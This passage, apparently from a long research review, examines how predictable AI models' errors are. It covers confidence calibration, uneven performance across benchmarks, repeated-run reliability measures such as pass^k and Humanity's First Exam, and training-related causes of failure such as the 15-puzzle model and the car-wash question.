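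Both models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence, the difficulty of the question, and its "feasibility", meaning how far someone could predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on the tasks that the experts rated easier and more feasible, so a scientist could predict a model's errors on these tasks better than the model could.

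The experts could have given the top feasibility rating to only a minority of tasks, because they were right on 80% of the tasks with that rating but only 20% of tasks overall. If they were right on at least 5% of the other tasks, the share s with the top rating must satisfy 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) ≤ 0.2. So s is at most 0.2, or about 80 of the 405 tasks.

Question format may also explain some of the pattern. Models generally did better on multiple-choice questions than on questions asking for an explanation or a number, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If experts rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible, a user could have predicted part of the difference without knowing any science.

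Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but the models' confidence stayed roughly the same. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so later models may be better at judging their own accuracy.

Zhou et al. and Sehwag et al. both find that people's judgments of difficulty help predict where models fail, even when the models' own ratings predict almost nothing.

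### Contrasts between domains

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows that model performance differs widely between domains.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93% | 81.2% (experts) |
| College-level problems with diagrams and charts (MMMU) | 88.2% | 88.6% (best expert) |
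| Tasks on a real computer (OSWorld) | 66.3% | about 72% |
| Reading analog clocks (ClockBench) | 50.6% | 90.1% |

The scores date from 2025 and early 2026. The clock figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and the report's opening summary gives it as 50.1%. By then, Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

ClockBench uses 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Models must report the time, or say that the clock shows an impossible time, and then do tasks such as adding hours or rotating a hand. The people who took the test were wrong on about one clock in ten, but their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models.

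A model's strength on other tasks is a poor guide to how well it reads clocks. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, in the same month that Stanford HAI listed it at 8.9% on ClockBench. An earlier leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* includes two pairs of closely related models in which the one that reasons more scored lower. The standard version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which is set to reason more, scored 11.1%.

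The same models can rank in opposite orders on two tasks that both involve telling time. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, reported by Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of calendar questions correctly but read only 5% of clocks correctly. Gemini 2.0 had the highest score on clocks, at 23%, but answered only 32% of the calendar questions correctly.

Describing such failures in more detail can make them more predictable. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post by synthsentience, reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the dial, and much less accurately when it stops short, as an hour hand usually does. If other researchers confirm this, an engineer could use the length of the needle to predict which pressure gauges a model will misread.

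Accuracy also varies across planning problems. Stanford HAI reports a comparison between GPT-5 and LAMA, a conventional program that searches systematically for a plan. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about a worker collecting spanners to tighten nuts, but only 14 of 45 about rovers exploring a planet. LAMA solved 15 of the spanner problems and 34 of the rover problems. Knowing that GPT-5 is "good at planning" would not have helped a user predict either of its results.

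Even within one profession, the error rate depends on what the test counts as a task. Stanford HAI reports that leading models score 60 to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. But *DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which sells evaluation data, requires models to search a client's tax records, notice issues the client has overlooked and produce finished work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. An answer had to score at least 95% on the graders' criteria to pass, so work with a few flaws counted as a complete failure.

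Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) shows a similar gap between partial and complete solutions in programming. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28.0% of 30 tasks, but on average it got 82.2% of the way to a solution. With so few tasks, the likely pass rate ranges from 13 to 42%. The model may be useful to a programmer who can finish a nearly complete solution, but the 28.0% pass rate is more relevant to one who needs code that works without being checked.

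### Wrong answers and refusals by subject

Accuracy does not distinguish a model that says it doesn't know from one that makes something up. To separate them, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose one for a wrong answer and score zero for declining, which gives an index between −100 and 100. At the test's launch in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. No model led in all six domains, and the leaders came from three different companies.

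Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. This is essentially the ratio that Zhou and colleagues used to measure how often models answer when they don't know. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* gives a range of 22 to 94% across 26 leading models on AA-Omniscience. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a model with a 22% rate would give about 9 wrong answers and decline 31 times, while a model with a 94% rate would give about 38 wrong answers and decline twice. The two would be equally accurate, but a user of the first would know about most of its failures because it declined to answer.

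Some recent models rarely make up an answer when they have documents to consult. Signal65, an analyst firm, asked models questions that their documents could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 10.3%. These rates come from one firm's test, and it is probably easier for a model to recognize that a document lacks an answer than to recognize a gap in what it has learned. Still, the rates suggest that the decline in avoidance between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was not a permanent result of building better models.

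Refusals can also depend on a question's subject rather than its difficulty. Safety rules make Claude Fable 5 refuse some questions in sensitive fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Vals AI passed those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the combined system scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as failures cut that score to 55.56%, but lowered the overall score on Vals AI's index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A chemist who relied on the overall score would badly misjudge how often the model would answer her questions, although she could at least see when it refused.

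### Diagnosis by models and doctors

Medicine has the largest body of direct comparisons with professionals. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies. The models diagnosed 52.1% of cases correctly on average. Physicians overall were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Non-expert physicians and the models had nearly the same accuracy, while expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate, a statistically significant difference.

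The pooled studies ended in mid-2024, so the result describes older models such as GPT-4, and the reviewers judged most of them to be at high risk of bias. The result also doesn't show whether the models failed on the same cases as the doctors. A model as accurate as a junior doctor could fail on the same rare diseases, and a supervisor would then know when to step in, but it could also fail on common diseases that the junior doctor would not miss.

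According to R&D World's summary of the evidence on clinical AI in Stanford HAI's report, nearly half of the studies in one review used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Exam questions usually include the important details and leave out irrelevant ones, so error rates on them may be a poor guide to error rates on a ward.

### Correlated abilities across models

Although each model performs unevenly, scores on different tests are related across models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three underlying factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for much of the variation between models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests. Models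 that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a single general factor, much like the one Spearman found in people.

As with people, correlated scores do not imply that a model is equally good at everything. If three models scored 60, 75 and 90% on a science exam and 10, 20 and 30% on reading clocks, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though every model is far worse at clocks. Such an analysis also uses total scores for whole tests, so it cannot show which questions a model will get wrong.

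The mix of models also affects the result. A sample that ranges from tiny models to large ones will produce high correlations, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. The leading models differ much less in general ability, so their particular strengths and weaknesses matter more when choosing between them. Opus 4.6's results on the Arena leaderboard and ClockBench are an example. The general factor is therefore more useful for deciding which of two very different models is stronger than for deciding where to check a strong model's work.

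### Is the unevenness fading?

Several writers expect models to remain uneven. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that models may stay excellent at some tasks and poor at others, partly because training works best where a computer can check the answer. Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of AI* (2025), describes progress as a series of bottlenecks, in which a single weakness holds a system back until developers fix it, and its abilities then improve sharply until another weakness limits them.

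Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, also expect jaggedness to last. But they also describe the opposing view, that jaggedness may be limited to one stage on the way to general intelligence because a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses.

Their own worked example favours the opposing view. They compared two Gemini models with people on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above it in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so the gap between the two tasks shrank from about 3.0 to 1.8 standard deviations.

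Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of their method, and two tasks are too few to establish a trend. Part of the narrowing also comes from the tests' maximum scores. Full marks would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15, and 1.57 above it on the puzzles. A model that got everything right on both would have a gap of only about 0.9 standard deviations, however much its abilities differed on harder problems.

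Clock reading is better evidence that specific weaknesses can shrink quickly. The best model in ClockBench's first round in 2025 scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026 the best score was 50.6%, and developers have released several stronger models since. People who expect unevenness to last can point out that most models in Stanford HAI's chart still scored below 20% that March, and that even the leader was 40 points behind people.

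Scores on known weaknesses are also a biased sample of model performance. Developers have a reason to fix a failure once a benchmark has made it well known, so models may improve faster on the failures researchers track than on unreported ones. A narrowing gap on clocks is therefore stronger evidence of progress on clocks than of progress on a model's other blind spots.

The two sides also measure different things. Morris and colleagues compare models with people, and by that measure a model can be uneven and still better than people at everything. Such a result would matter for forecasts of which jobs AI can do, but a user deciding which answers to check needs to know how the remaining errors are distributed. If a model is wrong on 2% of tasks, a forecast that gives every answer a 2% chance of being wrong has a mean squared error of about 0.02, and even perfect knowledge of the model's weak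 spots could remove no more than that. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over subjects and levels of difficulty, as Fable 5's seem to be over the tiers of FrontierMath, a breakdown by subject or difficulty would remove almost none of the forecast's error. Such a model would be more even and more accurate than its predecessors, but its rare failures would be harder to predict.

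## Failures on tasks a model can do

When a breakdown by subject or difficulty doesn't show where a model fails, testers can give it the same task several times or slightly alter a task it has already done correctly. Repetition reveals failures that occur by chance, while alterations reveal consistent failures on tasks similar to ones the model can do. For example, a model might always count the mugs in one photograph correctly and always miscount them in a similar one. A test that asks each question once records both kinds of failure as ordinary wrong answers.

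### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a task right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that all k succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ. For a task that a model gets right nine times in ten, both measures are 0.9 at k = 1, but at k = 10 pass@k is almost 1 and pass^k is about 0.35.

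| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 18.5% |

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, while pass^k approaches 0. Which measure matters depends on what a user can do about a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write code, since a programmer with automatic tests can generate many programs and keep one that passes. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. If an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking, the customer isn't helped by the fact that a second attempt would have gone well.

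Testers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model gets c of n runs right, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no mistake, which is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A model that gets five of six runs right has an estimated pass^4 of one third, because 10 of the 15 possible groups of four include its one mistake.

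Over a set of tasks, pass@k and pass^k are averages that depend on how the errors are spread across tasks. The hospital model with a 10% risk of error on every letter has the values in the table. For the model that always fails on handwritten letters and never on typed ones, both measures are 90% for every k. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the model never gets wrong, and pass@k approaches the share that it gets right at least occasionally. The gap between them approaches the share of tasks on which the result varies from run to run.

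Two attempts per task are enough to estimate how much of the forecasting error comes from chance. The difference between pass@2 and pass^2 is the average of 2p(1 − p), which is twice that part of the error. For the model with uniform risk, the difference is 99% minus 81%, or 0.18, and the chance part is 0.09.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind launched a test built around pass^k on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 elementary questions, which cover 20 basic skills. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

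The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled each question six times and did not let the models use web search or code.

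The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five models all reached 100% on the corresponding at-least-once score. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between a model's at-least-once score and the percentage of families it passed the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1.

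The size of this gap depends on how little the at-least-once score requires. If a single right answer anywhere in a family is enough, a model that is right on only 30% of independent attempts would get at least one of 16 right 99.7% of the time. The all-correct score is easier to interpret, because an at-least-once score of 100% would not show that the model could do all four variations.

Astra was right on 97.8% of attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few families.

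An error rate of 2.2% on 544 questions amounts to about 12 questions' worth of error, and 7.6% of 136 families is about 10 families, so each failed family accounts for slightly more than one question's worth of error on average. This would be consistent with the model getting one variation wrong nearly every time and the other three reliably right, or with it getting two variations wrong half the time each. Under the first pattern, a user who had watched the model answer the other three variations correctly would have good reason to trust it with the fourth, even though it would nearly always get that one wrong.

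With only 136 families, chance could move a score of 92.4% by four or five points in either direction. The ranking of close competitors is therefore uncertain, although chance is unlikely to explain Astra's lead of almost 19 points over Fable 5.2. The test has only two families on cause and effect and three on simple arithmetic, so it cannot provide a separate error rate for each skill.

### How the questions were chosen

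Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The models included the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and stronger ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd.

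The results therefore don't estimate how often a model fails on everyday questions, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, and ordinary users ask many that no model gets wrong. Some questions may also have qualified by chance. If each of the five models had a 2% error rate on a question, the 20 attempts would include at least one mistake about a third of the time. Later models would then do better on such questions partly because the original mistakes were accidents.

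Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months. Some of this progress may come from how the questions were selected, because the researchers chose them in May and June 2026 against the models of that time. But the developers can't simply have trained on the published questions, since 432 of the 544 are private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

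### Vision and extra reasoning

Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so the models erred at least about twice as often on questions with an image as on those without.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads the colour of a letter can reason correctly from the wrong colour and still give a wrong answer, which would explain the difference. An image in a question is a useful warning sign that users can see before asking, but an imprecise one, because the best models still answer most questions with images correctly.

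### How people did on the same questions

At least three of four independent human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. If that average covers the final set of original questions, all four raters were right on about 63% of them and one was wrong on the other 37%.

Astra's single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% is higher than the raters' average, although its figure also covers the variations. Researchers had selected the questions because models got them wrong and most people got them right. So the results show that the best model makes some mistakes that people find absurd, not that it makes more mistakes than people on simple questions.

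The raters' average also isn't comparable with the score for 16 correct answers in a row. A person who was 90.8% accurate and equally likely to err on every answer would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time, but people's errors cluster too, and someone who has worked out an answer once will probably repeat it. A fair comparison would need the same people to answer all four variations several times.

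### Rewording, new numbers and irrelevant details

Other researchers have altered questions from existing tests instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that can solve this kind of problem should solve every version. Scores varied from one set of versions to another, although the strongest models lost little on average.

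Adding an irrelevant detail reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of those he picks on the last day are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, but school problems rarely mention a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a pupil might also hesitate. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

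*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong et al., 2025) builds on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Leading models already scored close to full marks on IFEval. For each prompt, Dong and colleagues generated "cousin prompts", which ask for much the same thing with small changes in phrasing, framing or task. Their measure, reliable@k, counts a prompt as passed only if the model follows the instructions in all k of its cousins.

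With k set to 10, the score of the worst affected of 46 models fell by 61.8%. Part of any such fall would occur even if the changes in wording had no effect. A model that follows 95% of instructions, with evenly spread errors, would get all ten cousin prompts right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To show that a model is sensitive to wording, a tester also has to repeat each prompt unchanged and compare the variation between cousins with the variation between repeats. The all-correct score is still the relevant measure for a company whose customers phrase the same request in many ways.

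### Mistakes in the answer key

A test can measure very low error rates only if its answer key is correct. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, but so does a model that gives those same wrong answers and gets another 3% of the questions wrong. Developers who see several models level off at 97% may conclude that all the remaining errors are in the key.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 popular tests, removing those with wrong or ambiguous answers, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". The leading models of the time still made mistakes on the revised questions, including elementary mathematics word problems.

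Removing the faulty questions revealed that some of the real failures, which had been easy to mistake for noise in the test, followed a pattern. A few models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually named the first event when asked which of two events in a text happened second. These models could read the text and understand the order of events in other questions. The weakness was stable and specific, so anyone who had read the paper could have predicted the wrong answer.

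Errors in answer keys also affect measures of confidence. After other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 with results on the remaining 26. Accuracy was higher on the 26 tasks, and calibration improved most clearly among the reliability measures. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if its answer is marked wrong because of an error in the key. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

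### Agents over repeated runs

In the same Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues extended repeated testing from single questions to agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 cleaned τ-bench tasks and on 165 GAIA tasks, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps.

The researchers ran every task five times, then ran it with five rewordings of the instructions. They also gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After finishing a task, each agent rated its own confidence. The researchers grouped 12 measures into four dimensions.

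| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on every run | For results: the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Coping with failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Agreement between the agent's confidence and its results | 1 minus the Brier score |
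| Safety | Breaking rules, and how much harm follows | 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers kept safety separate because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, with the highest severity each time, still scores 0.99 for safety.

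Under the formula for consistent results, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds on four and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. It also scores 1 if it fails on all five, because a user can count on consistent failure too. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 instead of 0, since on some tasks it will get the same result in four or all five runs by chance.

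Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months that the models cover. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

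Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula could also explain this more simply. A weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets the maximum consistency score on them, while a stronger model that solves those tasks half the time scores close to zero.

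Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

The discrimination figures for τ-bench are based on little data. An agent that solves 22 of the 26 tasks has only four failures to compare with its successes, so a high confidence rating on one failed task could change its AUROC considerably. The GAIA result is less encouraging, and it is more reliable because GAIA has more than six times as many tasks.

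The Brier score depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its measures as independent of it. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79 for predictability, while one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores about 0.95. In neither case can the user tell from the stated confidence which tasks went wrong. Greater accuracy therefore raises a model's predictability score somewhat on its own, which makes it more striking that the overall improvement was small.

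Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They tested agents on two sets of tasks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each set, so results might differ with another. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules, and it can make mistakes. The choice and weighting of the 12 measures was partly subjective. Agents may also behave less consistently in ordinary use, with random word choice switched on.

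### Systematic and random error

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error is random in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They split the error on a task into bias, which is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results scatter around that average. For a task that a model simply gets right or wrong, with success probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p, and the split is

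1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the systematic error and the second is the random error. If a model succeeds nine times in ten, its error of 0.1 consists of 0.01 systematic and 0.09 random error. Hägele and colleagues call the random share of the error, here 90%, "incoherence". Across all the letters, incoherence is 90% for the hospital model with uniform risk and zero for the model that can't read handwriting.

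When a task has only two possible outcomes, the random share equals p. A model that becomes more accurate without becoming perfect will then look more incoherent, even though it makes fewer random errors once p is above one half. Tasks with several possible wrong answers are more informative, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, while one whose wrong answers vary is partly guessing.

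Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more random the longer models reasoned or acted, in every task and model they measured. The pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it does not arise only because harder tasks take longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their failures only slightly less random. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several, larger models failed more randomly than smaller ones.

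If these results carry over to newer models, failures on long tasks will be hard to predict from a list of known weaknesses, because the same agent may fail a task on one run and succeed on the next. Combining several attempts reduced the random part of the error in the study, but it can't correct a payment that an agent has already sent.

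## Why a model fails close to what it does well

A failure that recurs on the same kind of task has a cause, and knowing the cause may show where else the model will fail. With a random failure, an overseer can do little except estimate how often it occurs. Researchers have traced recurring failures to the text a model first learns from and to how developers later train and score it, and several of these causes can affect the same model.

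### A small model trained on the 15 puzzle

The link between training and failure is easiest to see when the training data is fully known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid.

Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 symbols, one for each square, and each move as the number of the tile that slid into the empty square. A full stop marked the end. A conventional program solved a million random boards in this notation, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions. To play, it received the 16 symbols of a new board and kept adding the most probable next symbol.

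The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with the same moves the program would have made. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

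Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is a 72% chance that the million training boards included no such board. The training data still contained a million final moves, one per solution, but these almost always came after many other moves rather than directly after the starting board.

A test on 3,000 random boards would almost certainly miss this weakness, because it would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a board that close to the solution. Anyone who knew that the training boards were random could have predicted the failure without running a test. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the weakness, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

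The puzzle shows that imitation can produce expert play alongside elementary failures. Large language models learn from far more varied text and then go through further training, so the puzzle doesn't show how many of the failures of commercial models arise this way.

### Prerequisites and gaps in human learning

Bhatia points out that human learners fail in the opposite direction. A person starting the puzzle needs to know what a solved board looks like, because that is the aim of the game. The model was given only examples of moves, and the solved board was implied by where those examples stopped. If a person has a hard skill, an observer can infer that they also have the easier skills it includes, as solving equations includes decimals, but this inference fails for a model that learned the hard skill by imitation.

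One objection is that human learning leaves gaps too, as the bat-and-ball puzzle showed. Another example is the psychologist Peter Wason's 1966 card test. Four cards show A, G, 7 and 8, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The right choice is the A and the 8, since an A behind the 8 would break the rule. Upworthy's *Only 1 in 10 people passed this 4-card logic test* cites a failure rate of 90 to 96%. Hannah Fry, a mathematics professor at Cambridge who had seen a version before, initially dismissed the 8. People do better when the cards show drinkers' ages and drinks and the rule is about underage drinking.

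People can therefore also fail at an unfamiliar form of a problem they can solve in a familiar form. The objection is right that prerequisites don't guarantee an even set of abilities. But many people share the same gaps, and psychologists have had decades to find them. A new model has new training data, so its gaps may differ from its predecessor's.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word of internet text, a process called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of this training in tasks that seem unrelated to it. They expected models to do better when the task was common, when the correct answer was probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the question was probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including some with fixed rules, where probability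 should make no difference.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when 9/5 and 32 were replaced with 7/5 and 31.

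GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was, even when the task stayed the same. It decoded 51% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

Suppose the coded letters fit a rare word five times better than a common one, but the common word appears 20 times as often in text. A system that weighs both kinds of evidence will favour the common word by four to one, even though the cipher allows only the rare one. The better a model decodes, the less word frequency affects its answer.

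A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. They found much less difference between common and rare tasks. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Some of the differences were small because the tests were too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using lists in which every word began with "i", the model was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Accuracy also still depended on how probable the answer was. On ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

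The model generally reasoned longer when the answer was improbable, so long reasoning could be a warning sign. Both studies tested models that are now at least two years old, and stronger models may show the effect only on harder tasks.

An overseer can usually tell beforehand that a task is unusual. Even without knowing the answer, she may know which answers would be surprising. If the same effect occurs when a model copies drug doses, its errors will cluster on letters with unusual doses, which it will replace with the usual ones. This prediction extrapolates from word puzzles to hospital work, but a clerk could easily check it by comparing the errors on common and rare doses.

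### Conspicuous cues and unstated conditions

Models also fail on plain questions with ordinary answers, and rarity doesn't explain those failures. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four, including ChatGPT and Claude, recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to "salience bias", in which an explicit number outweighs an unstated requirement. In one reply it reproduces, a chatbot calls the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommends walking.

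*BrainBench* (2026), a test of brainteasers, attributes the failure to a habit learned from text, where a short distance usually means that walking is sensible. It argues that models have the relevant knowledge about cars but don't apply it. Models averaged 40% on its questions about unstated physical requirements.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They also asked the same models about trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose driving to the car wash at any distance.

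None of the seven models did. In every model, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models recommended walking at 100 metres and changed to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but for the same kind of reason. It only weakly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its log-odds in favour of walking there were 0.9, a probability of 71%. Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 leaves −1.6, or about 17%, so it chose driving. Someone who had asked it only about the car wash would have concluded that it had taken the need for the car into account.

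To separate the two explanations for a right answer, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. They defined selectivity as

S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time the requirement applied but also 18% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and the best of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is flattering because the researchers kept only questions on which raters mostly agreed.

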